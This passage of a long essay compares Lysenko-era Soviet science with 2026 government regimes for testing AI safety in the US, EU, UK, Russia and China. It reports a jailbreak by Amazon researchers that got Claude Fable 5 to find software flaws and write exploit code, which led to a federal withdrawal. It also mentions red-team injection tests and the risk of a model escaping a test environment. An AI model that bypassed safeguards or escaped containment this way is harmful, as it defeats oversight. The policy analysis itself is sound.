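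Soviet cosmology had no Lysenko and no purge, and the Party never banned the subject, but from 1934 to 1958 Soviet scientists published no cosmological models of the kind that Western astronomers were debating. They reviewed the foreign models as mathematics and avoided asking whether any of them described the real universe. Kragh (2012), in *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism*, attributes this to political pressure and self-censorship. Kragh explains that Party philosophers followed Friedrich Engels in holding that the universe was infinite and eternal, and that a universe with a beginning looked to them like religion in disguise.

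Pechenkin describes a milder version of the same thing in physics and chemistry, where the campaigns encouraged conformity and narrowed the questions people asked but did not destroy research. Cosmology is evidence that an official view can displace research without orders or arrests, at least in a small field that nobody in power needs. But cosmologists' silence caused no crop losses, unlike the advice to plant acorns in clusters.

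### Lysenko's biology outside the Soviet Union

After 1948 Soviet officials promoted Lysenko's biology in allied countries. Kragh quotes a letter from the British astronomer Harold Spencer Jones, who had just returned from a meeting of the Polish academy and was alarmed that a Russian delegate there had said genetics must develop along Marxist lines. Communist governments across eastern Europe officially supported the doctrine, but they differed greatly in how they treated geneticists.

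East German schoolbooks contained Lysenko's theories until 1964, but the theories had little effect on research. The geneticist Hans Stubbe ran the plant research institute at Gatersleben and also headed the country's academy of agricultural sciences. He repeated the experiments on grafted tomatoes and found that grafting did not change the plants' heredity. Lysenko's own tomato trial had lacked this kind of independent check, and Stubbe could carry it out in a Communist state because Lysenko's supporters did not control his institute. East German scientists also had colleagues in West Berlin, and geneticists whom the government treated badly could leave until it closed the border in 1961.

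The Polish press attacked Mendelian genetics fiercely. Wacław Gajewski, a prominent opponent of Lysenko, lost contact with students but continued his research at Warsaw's botanical garden. Poland quickly dropped Lysenkoism from 1956, and two years later Gajewski became head of a new genetics department at the University of Warsaw. Because he had kept up his research, he was ready to teach again as soon as he was allowed.

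Hungary purged its textbooks, institutes and university courses. But according to Szabó's *The presence and perception of Lysenkoism and Michurinist biology* (2014), the Hungarian academy's Genetic Institute, under Barna Győrffy, apparently held out until Lysenko's fall. Lysenko visited in January 1960 to answer more than 200 questions from Hungarian scientists. One of them, Sándor Igali, later recalled that the audience listened in embarrassment. Szabó finds that Lysenkoists and geneticists had more in common than they admitted, since both wanted to make nature serve human needs. That may have helped the institute present its plant-breeding research as useful to the state.

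Czechoslovakia was harsher, although Mendel had grown his peas there, in Brno. Jaroslav Kříženecký criticised Lysenko in his lectures, lost his university post in 1949 and went to prison in 1958.

Lysenkoism dominated biology in China from 1949 until August 1956, when the Communist Party let both sides argue freely at a symposium in Qingdao and then allowed both to teach. Although the Party had permitted criticism of Lysenko's ideas, officials still applied them to farming. During the Great Leap Forward, the crash programme that began in 1958, they made farmers sow crops far too densely, partly because Lysenko denied that plants of the same species compete. The crowded crops grew poorly, which added to a famine that had much larger causes, such as officials seizing grain on the basis of false harvest reports.

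Stubbe and Győrffy both had the standing to protect their institutes. But Nikolai Vavilov was more eminent than either when the police arrested him, so standing helps only if the authorities hesitate to attack the person who has it. Foreign contacts were similarly unreliable protection. Borinskaya and colleagues point out that Soviet geneticists once had excellent contacts, including Hermann Muller and Calvin Bridges, two of the Americans who had built up fruit-fly genetics, who both worked in the Soviet Union. They add that people with such ties became suspects during the Cold War.

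Lax enforcement is the most convincing explanation of what protected these countries, although it partly just restates what happened. Timing helps explain why enforcement was lax. Most of these governments adopted the doctrine only four or five years before Stalin died, and none had already shot or imprisoned many of its leading agricultural scientists, as the Soviet Union had in the 1930s.

### What historians blame

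Lysenko needed a protector at the top, but it did not have to be Stalin. If Stalin's personal rule was the cause, fields should have prospered or suffered according to what caught his attention, and linguistics closely fits that pattern. But Lysenko should also have fallen when Stalin died in 1953, and he did not. Pollock (2009), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, places the official criticism of Lysenko in Stalin's last years within a wider shift, in which the Party began to put more weight on whether a scientific claim was true. This trend grew stronger in nearly every other science during the later 1950s, but Lysenko held on in agriculture because Khrushchev wanted to restore the importance of loyalty to the Party.

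If Marxist philosophy explained which theories suffered, those hardest to reconcile with it should have suffered most. Cosmology fits this prediction, but physics does not. Nor does the defeat of Marr, whose theory of language was the most openly Marxist. Stalin himself had crossed the class rhetoric out of Lysenko's report. David Joravsky and Loren Graham, two American historians of Soviet science, also doubted that Marxism led to belief in the inheritance of acquired traits. Kojevnikov argues that Soviet ideology was inconsistent enough for scholars to defend many different positions in its language. On that view, scholars drew their accusations from philosophy, but it did not determine who won.

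Nikolai Krementsov's *Stalinist Science* (1997) puts more weight on the way the state organised research. Because scientists depended on the state for posts and money, they competed for powerful patrons. If this explanation is right, similar fights should have broken out in every field, and the side with the better patron should have won. That is roughly what happened in physics, physiology and linguistics. Kojevnikov agrees that scientists competed for patrons but disputes Krementsov's claim that Party agencies set out to control science completely. He thinks officials often had no plan for a field and intervened when scientists asked them to. If he is right, scientists bear more of the blame, because they did much to bring the politicians in. Neither account explains why a false theory lasted so long in biology.

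One possible reason is Roll-Hansen's explanation, wishful thinking under pressure for practical results. According to *The Lysenko Effect by Nils Roll-Hansen*, a summary of his book, he gives this more weight than Stalin's despotism or interference by Party officials. If he is right, the worst errors should occur in applied fields where the promised benefit is large and failure is hard to recognise, and people should believe in them before anyone forces them to. This fits Vavilov's early enthusiasm for vernalization and the fact that cosmology had no Lysenko. It explains less about 1948, when many biologists had stopped believing and the leadership had to use force. Wishful thinking is also common in countries that never banned a science. Similarly, a Times Higher Education review of Roll-Hansen's book suggests that the planning of science turns into the policing of thought only under rather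 special conditions.

A combination of Roll-Hansen's and Krementsov's explanations fits the comparisons best. Wishful thinking explains how a poor method won support, and dependence on state patrons explains how its supporters could then shut out their critics. Stalin's personal decisions explain the timing and why biology and linguistics had opposite outcomes.

### The conditions that mattered

The table compares five cases on the conditions that seem to have determined the outcome. All five had a one-party state willing to take sides in scientific disputes.

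| Case | One patron for posts and journals | Urgent demand for results | Failure slow to show or easy to hide | Punishment for dissent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics | Yes, from August 1948 | Yes, for food | Yes | Dismissal, with arrests in recent memory | Research collapsed and a false doctrine ruled |
| Soviet physics | No, the academy, ministry and bomb project shared control | Yes, for the bomb | No, for the bomb | Public criticism and some lost posts | Research advanced |
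| Soviet physiology | Yes, from 1950 | Moderate | Partly | Dismissal | One school gained a monopoly |
| Soviet cosmology | Yes, but officials took little interest | No | Yes | Pressure without a purge | Scientists avoided the subject |
| East German genetics | No, a geneticist headed the agricultural academy | Yes, for food | Yes | Mild | Research continued |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions by calculation, and some of the entries are matters of judgment. Still, East German officials also wanted food, and their harvest results came no sooner and were no easier to interpret. Geneticists there had a different employer and faced milder punishments, and they survived. In cosmology, research stopped even without urgent demand, so displacing a field takes fewer conditions than causing a disaster on the scale of Soviet genetics.

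The conditions also made one another worse. A government in a hurry favours whoever promises the fastest results, and if that person's supporters then control the scientific posts, critics have nowhere else to work. Punishment also further delays evidence that is already slow to arrive, because farmers who fear it do not report bad harvests.

In 1965, after Khrushchev's fall, the state still employed every geneticist in the country and needed more grain, but critics no longer risked their jobs and outsiders could inspect Lysenko's records. His doctrine lost its official standing within months, under the same one-party government that had enforced it. This suggests that the barriers to criticism and inspection were easier to remove than the state's control of employment or its need for grain.

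## Which governments assess AI safety, and what force do their findings have?

As of December 2026, none of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom certifies any frontier model as safe in general. American officials have the most practical power over releases and publish the least about how they use it. The European Commission can inspect models, restrict them and fine their developers, but companies don't need its approval before a release. British officials test models but cannot block any of them. Five questions help to compare these arrangements: who tests, against what standard, whether anyone publishes the results, what happens when a model fails, and whether other people may test and disagree.

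### The American order on early access

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well AI models can carry out advanced computer operations, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models".

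Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer gives the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials help to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer, because this first release is limited to the partners.

The benchmark measures ability, as Tern's break-in tasks did. A model with a high score comes under the framework, but the order does not set a score above which a developer must withhold the model. The order calls for tests of cyber capability only, so it does not require testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, for example. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning AI with human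 values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

On paper, a company that declines to take part breaks no rule. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A legal analysis in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a new law or some existing statutory power, and the order cites no such power. Another writer for Just Security thought the benchmark a sound basis for reviewing models and regretted that the administration would not make the review binding. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested vetting models as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines, "just like an FDA drug". In May Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft, hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it might slow American companies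 in their race with China.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the U.S. government's National Institute of Standards and Technology examine their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for making the results public.

### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

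Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different law to take two models off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while only a small group of organisations working on computer defence could use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

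The Commerce Department responded with a directive under its export control powers, which let it require a licence before anyone sends a sensitive product abroad. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive barred foreign users everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, the company shut off both models for everyone.

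Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter did not detail the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence. Before Fable's release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. These tests did not protect the company, because the government had announced no standard that a model could pass. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

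Anthropic checked Amazon's report and found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the attack code. If that is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and the government published no evidence that could be used to check its account. Officials might also have worried less about those particular flaws than about what a better bypass could unlock, since only the safeguards separated Fable's users from the abilities of Mythos.

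Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong, which makes it harder to understand why the department had acted.

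On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. He also mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not elaborate.

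Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. He cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with officials on how it releases current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. The 18-day dispute over one bypass thus gave the government some influence over models Anthropic had not yet built.

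A finding by outside researchers prompted the ban, so officials had not ignored independent testing. But while the models were switched off, nobody outside the company could check either side's claims about them. Baran reports that more than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

### Why Lawfare calls it licensing

The phrase "de facto licensing" comes from the title of an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In that article, *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) asks which models the government's framework covers and who has access to it. He had already explained the label in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that several steps together did.

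After the withdrawal of Fable, every developer knew that the government could remove a model from sale without warning. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials, and said the government had requested this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to release the model broadly. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In Conner's view, officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, as a licensing authority would.

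Some commentators on the right had reached the same conclusion sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) restates an argument made when Trump signed the order, that it really set up compulsory approval, and treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute instead suggested, in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), that the administration's priority was "taking down Anthropic", which had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats GPT-5.6 as showing that the government was not singling Anthropic out, since OpenAI also had to wait despite having no such quarrel. Both explanations could be partly right if officials began with a company they disliked and then found the method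 useful.

Conner describes the withdrawal as a warning to companies that don't comply with requests. That part of the argument is weaker, because Anthropic had been working with the government on the order for weeks and had let it test Fable's safeguards. The withdrawal is better evidence that cooperation doesn't protect a company, which may put even more pressure on developers to ask permission first.

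An ordinary licensing law would also give a company a published standard, a way to apply, reasons for any refusal and a court in which to challenge them. A developer under the American arrangement has no public version of any of these. But it can still legally release a model without asking, unless the Commerce Department or another agency steps in. Conner's description would look much less convincing if a company released a covered model against officials' wishes without consequences.

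The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* complains that only a handful of large companies will learn the evaluation criteria. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do well on published ones. But Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes publishing the rule that decides which models are reviewed while keeping the tests themselves classified. While the rule is secret, a small developer may not know whether it is subject to review.

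The lack of published criteria also makes it hard to detect abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. These could include demands about a model's output on political subjects.

### The September Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September, is voluntary, though its supporters call it "morally binding". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project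 optimism and police yourselves".

The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

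Another problem is that the companies will hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. Because those standards are internal, two companies could pass audits of quite different strictness. An auditor could usefully start by checking a company's existing safety policy, but readers would need to see that policy to know what the auditor's approval meant.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Avani Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but her question is fair. In financial auditing, public bodies license accountants and can punish them for bad work, whereas the published deadlines don't mention any required qualifications for AI auditors. The penalty for missing a deadline is embarrassment, and the companies choose and pay their auditors.

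### The European Union's two systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The rules for models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Developers still do most of the testing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The developer must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with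 the Act. Each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable and has to justify the choice to the Commission's AI Office. The standard is therefore partly the company's own, like Halden's limit for Tern, but a public authority can challenge it.

The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do so when a developer's documents leave its compliance in doubt, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Commission's scientific advisory panel. The developer has to provide access, which can include the source code. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to respond before being fined, and the EU's Court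 of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

Under the Code, a developer sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, but it doesn't need a licence or have to wait for an answer. If the Commission takes no action, its staff may have found nothing wrong or may not have looked yet. Only the company and the AI Office see most of the detailed results, since signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. Outside researchers may test released models and publish criticism, and the Code asks signatories to give some independent evaluators free access.

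The high-risk rules do lead to something like a certificate. Suppose a software firm uses Tern to build a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the firm would have to carry out a conformity assessment before selling the tool. It would check the tool against legal requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, sign a declaration, and add the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. For most uses on the list, the firm does the assessment itself and no outsider examines the product.

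An outside body may have to assess some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Its certificates last for up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. A company that follows an approved European standard gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. A gap in the standard, like the one in the coffee pot example, would therefore affect every assessment that relied on that standard.

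These assessments are not yet compulsory. They were due to become so for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late.

Even when the rules apply, the CE mark will cover how the hiring tool ranks nurses but not whether Tern can break into a hospital's network. The mark also won't be final, because the Act lets national authorities act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people. The resolutions of August 1948 gave Soviet officials no similar way to reconsider.

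### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has the least legal power of the three but may best understand what its tests can show. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how well the developers' safeguards work. Companies give the institute early access voluntarily. It cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

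The institute said in a 2024 account of its approach that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to declare any system "safe". Developers remain responsible for deciding whether to release their models. A British hospital therefore has no official certificate that would let it treat a system's safety as settled, but a company can still mention the institute's tests in its publicity, as Anthropic did when it defended Fable.

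The institute publishes some of its findings and keeps others confidential, partly for security reasons. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so a university team can build similar tests and compare the results. Outsiders cannot do the same with the American benchmark because they cannot see its questions.

The drawback of this openness is that the institute depends on the companies' goodwill. If a developer refused access or released a model despite a worrying result, British officials could only complain, privately or in public. American policy could also end their access. Conner asks whether the unpublished US framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute might have to wait for a model's public release.

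### An airworthiness certificate for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants much stronger regulation, in which powerful AI would need something like the airworthiness certificate an aircraft must have before it carries passengers. The developer would have to show that the AI was safe enough, and regulators would not have to prove it dangerous. Russell told the US Senate in July 2023 that a system should be disqualified for behaviour such as copying itself or breaking into other computers.

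In aviation, regulators approve a design after long analysis and testing, then check that each aircraft matches it. Engineers aim for less than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from any one cause. They cannot fly a billion hours to check, so they calculate. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

(1/100,000) × (1/100,000) = 1 in 10 billion.

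Nobody can yet do this calculation for a frontier model. Its safeguards are not independent, as two hydraulic pumps can be, because one clever prompt may get past several at once. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and attackers look for prompts that the testers did not try.

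Russell could reply that this is a reason to build AI differently, since society would not let an airline fly a plane whose makers could not explain why it stayed up. That position is consistent, but present frontier models might then not qualify. A regulator under pressure to approve something might settle for a weaker test and keep the impressive name. Aviation faces this danger too. The US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

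### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different law in his November 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Under it, frontier companies would have to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. A company would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

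Russell's certificate would come at release, while Amodei's plan would apply earlier, because a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it, for instance by escaping from a test environment. The plan also resembles what Anthropic requested in June, when it supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company therefore objected to how officials had used their power over Fable, not to their having such a power.

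Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control. Fixed costs can have this effect. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million cannot afford to compete. Large companies can also lend regulators their experts and end up writing the tests.

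The charge deserves to be taken seriously, since Anthropic would be one of the few companies able to meet the rules easily. But Amodei aimed the plan at frontier laboratories, which already spend far more than a start-up could, and the waiting period would slow Anthropic as well. The effect on smaller companies would depend largely on where legislators set the threshold and whether they moved it as costs fell. The objection also applies to the existing system. Its standard, which no legislature has voted on, is known only to a few large companies, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals.

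The table compares the arrangements as they stood in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Standard | Results public? | If a model or company falls short | May others test and disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US early-access framework | Government, with developers' consent | Classified cyber benchmark | No | No stated penalty | Yes, but they cannot repeat the official tests |
| US export controls, as used in June | No set tester; an Amazon report prompted the action | None published | No official test report | Licence requirement, which led to full withdrawal | Yes, but not while the model was off |
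| US Accord | Company teams and hired auditors | Each company's own, due 31 January 2027 | No published requirement | No legal penalty | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers, and the Commission if it chooses | AI Act, with a voluntary code | Partly | Required changes, restriction, withdrawal or fines | Yes |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Mostly suppliers, sometimes outside bodies | AI Act and European standards | Declaration, but not the full file | No lawful sale, or fines | Yes, and authorities can act despite a CE mark |
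| UK AI Security Institute | Institute staff, with developers' consent | No pass mark | Partly | No legal consequence | Yes, with free testing software |

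## Do any official AI tests measure political conformity?

At least one does. A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025 bases part of a model's score on whether its answers respect "core socialist values". Russia is preparing a test of "traditional values" for models that want state support. The United States asks companies to keep the language models they sell to federal agencies politically neutral, but it has no official test. None of these rules forbids anyone to dispute a finding that a model is safe or dangerous, so none repeats what Soviet officials did to genetics in August 1948. However, some of them blur the difference between dangerous and unwelcome answers.

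### Content rules, safety findings and bans on dispute

Suppose a government tells Halden, the invented company from the first section, that its model Tern must never insult the national flag. This is a content rule, which limits what a product may output. It may be oppressive or silly, but it can't be false, because it makes no claim about the world. A statement that Tern completes only 12 of 100 break-in tasks is a safety finding, and anyone with access to Tern can check it. A ban on dispute, like the one the August 1948 orders imposed in practice, stops people from checking such findings or publishing their results. If Soviet officials had endorsed Lysenko but left his critics their posts and laboratories, the mistake would probably have done much less harm.

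However, content rules can have some of the same effects as a ban. If Soviet schools had used chatbots, a rule requiring the chatbots to teach Michurinist biology would have kept pupils from learning that anyone disagreed with it. Unlike a rule against obscenity, which hides no evidence about heredity, a rule that a model must agree with officials on a question of fact might hide a great deal of evidence.

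### Russia's test of traditional values

In late July 2026 Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first law on AI, which creates two kinds of official status for large models, sovereign and national. According to www1.ru's report on the bill, *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026), a Russian company must build a sovereign model entirely by itself and run it on infrastructure in Russia. A national model may include open-source components as long as the key development is Russian. To gain either status, a model must comply with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values".

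SecurityLab's *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности* (2026) ("Russian AI Models Will Have to Pass a Test on Traditional Values") describes the procedure that officials and companies were discussing that August. The developer would first assess its own model, then submit the results with a description of its architecture and filters. A state-approved laboratory would review the results and could run its own tests. It would use benchmarks that the government and industry had prepared together, and would try to trick the model into breaking its own rules by hiding malicious instructions in its input. The digital ministry would help write the criteria, along with the Federal Security Service (FSB) and FSTEC, the agency responsible for technical information security, and would make the final decision.

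Officials and companies agreed to use several laboratories instead of one, according to CNews's *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026) ("Russian AI Will Be Tested for Spirituality and Morality"). Using several gives some protection against one laboratory's mistakes, though developers might look for the most lenient one. The laboratories would be independent of the developers but not of the state, which would choose them and could overrule them.

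A model with either status would get preference in state purchasing, access to data in government systems and early use in certain sectors, starting with education and public services. Developers who don't want these benefits can skip the test, and a Russian company could still sell a model that had failed it. How useful that option is depends on how many customers the company has besides the state.

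Officials don't plan to write a new list of values because Putin's Decree 809 of 2022 already contains one. It includes justice, civic-mindedness and historical memory. SecurityLab reports that nobody has settled how to turn these into measurable criteria. If a test asked whether the Soviet Union was right to sign its 1939 pact with Nazi Germany, a historian could describe the arguments on each side, but someone grading the answer for "historical memory" would have to know which answer officials want. Russia comes close to banning dispute on this subject, since a 2021 law forbids people to publicly equate the Soviet Union's role in the war with Nazi Germany's.

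Meduza's *Yandex reportedly developed a test to measure AI's 'spiritual and moral values'* (2026) reports that the technology company Yandex proposed a design for the benchmark. The FSB wanted the questions kept secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. Companies objected that a secret test would be too complex and would slow development. Secrecy is easier to defend for the American cyber benchmark, because a model either gets into the computer or doesn't. A developer whose model failed a secret test of historical memory might never find out which of the model's opinions had been marked wrong.

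Russian specialists have been able to criticise AI regulation on technical grounds. In May 2026 Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov, three researchers from an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told a forum that legal rules for AI had to be based on what the technology could do. They added that people were already ignoring proposals that lacked clear criteria and tools for checking compliance. A year earlier, researchers from the same institute and the Presidential Academy had published *SLAVA* (Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of political and social values. But saying that a value is hard to measure is much safer than saying that the state has chosen the wrong values.

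The test would become more serious if Russia applied the same criteria to foreign models. A March 2026 proposal would have restricted ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to protect traditional values, and the law's drafters left foreign models to later regulations. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026) traces the proposal to a military doctrine that has treated people's values as a security battlefield since at least 2014. If officials see values that way, they would consider an unwelcome opinion a danger in itself, and a content rule would no longer differ from a safety finding.

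### China's question banks

China's requirement comes from its 2023 rules on generative AI. Article 4 uses the phrase "core socialist values", which Tech Jacks Solutions points out is a legal term. The tests are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, several universities and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it when companies register their services, so ignoring it would be risky.

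The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, but also promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity, which many governments restrict. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copying protected work, and seven concern personal rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

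| Test | Smallest permitted question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers |
| Model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

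Because of the third test, a model cannot pass by refusing to talk about China at all. The questions must cover the country's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. The answers must still not harm the national image, so the developer has to teach the model an acceptable way to discuss these subjects.

The 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together, which gives politics a lot of weight. The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups, but only 20 for each of the other 14. The eight political risks therefore account for at least 400 questions, or a fifth of a bank of 2,000. A model that failed all of those would score about 80% and fail the test. If the developer writes only the minimum 20 questions for each of the other 14 risks, a model could fail all 200 questions on ten of them, including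 privacy and inaccurate medical advice, and still score about 90%, depending on which questions are sampled.

The standard also includes technical requirements that would fit any security standard. Developers must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and regularly audit the code they use. They must watch for injection attacks and data theft, keep the computers that train a model separate from those that serve its users, and repeat the safety assessment after important updates. But none of the 31 risks specifically covers help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the main concern of British testers. Although such help could come under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", a developer could fill the question bank without asking about cyberattacks or biological weapons, so Tern might pass despite completing 40 break-in tasks.

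The standard does not stop outsiders from contradicting a company's results. Outside evaluators can use the same methods, and companies must provide a way for the public to complain. Chinese researchers regularly publish techniques for getting past models' safeguards. But other laws restrict political speech in China, so a researcher who argued that a supposedly harmful answer about the government was true would take a much greater risk than one who published such a technique.

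The requirement that most resembles Lysenkoism is that developers must bring their models' answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This is sensible where scientists are free to disagree, because the mainstream view will usually be the best available. But in the Soviet Union in 1949, a tester applying it could have marked Mendel's three-to-one ratio as an error.

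### Neutrality as a condition of sale

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy: they must be truthful and admit uncertainty, and they must not slant their answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". The order's one example of such a dogma was diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said DEI was the order's main target.

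Budget director Russell Vought's guidance to agencies on applying the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), left out the DEI example. Axios found that it read more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts. Agencies must ask a seller for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, help for users, and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests.

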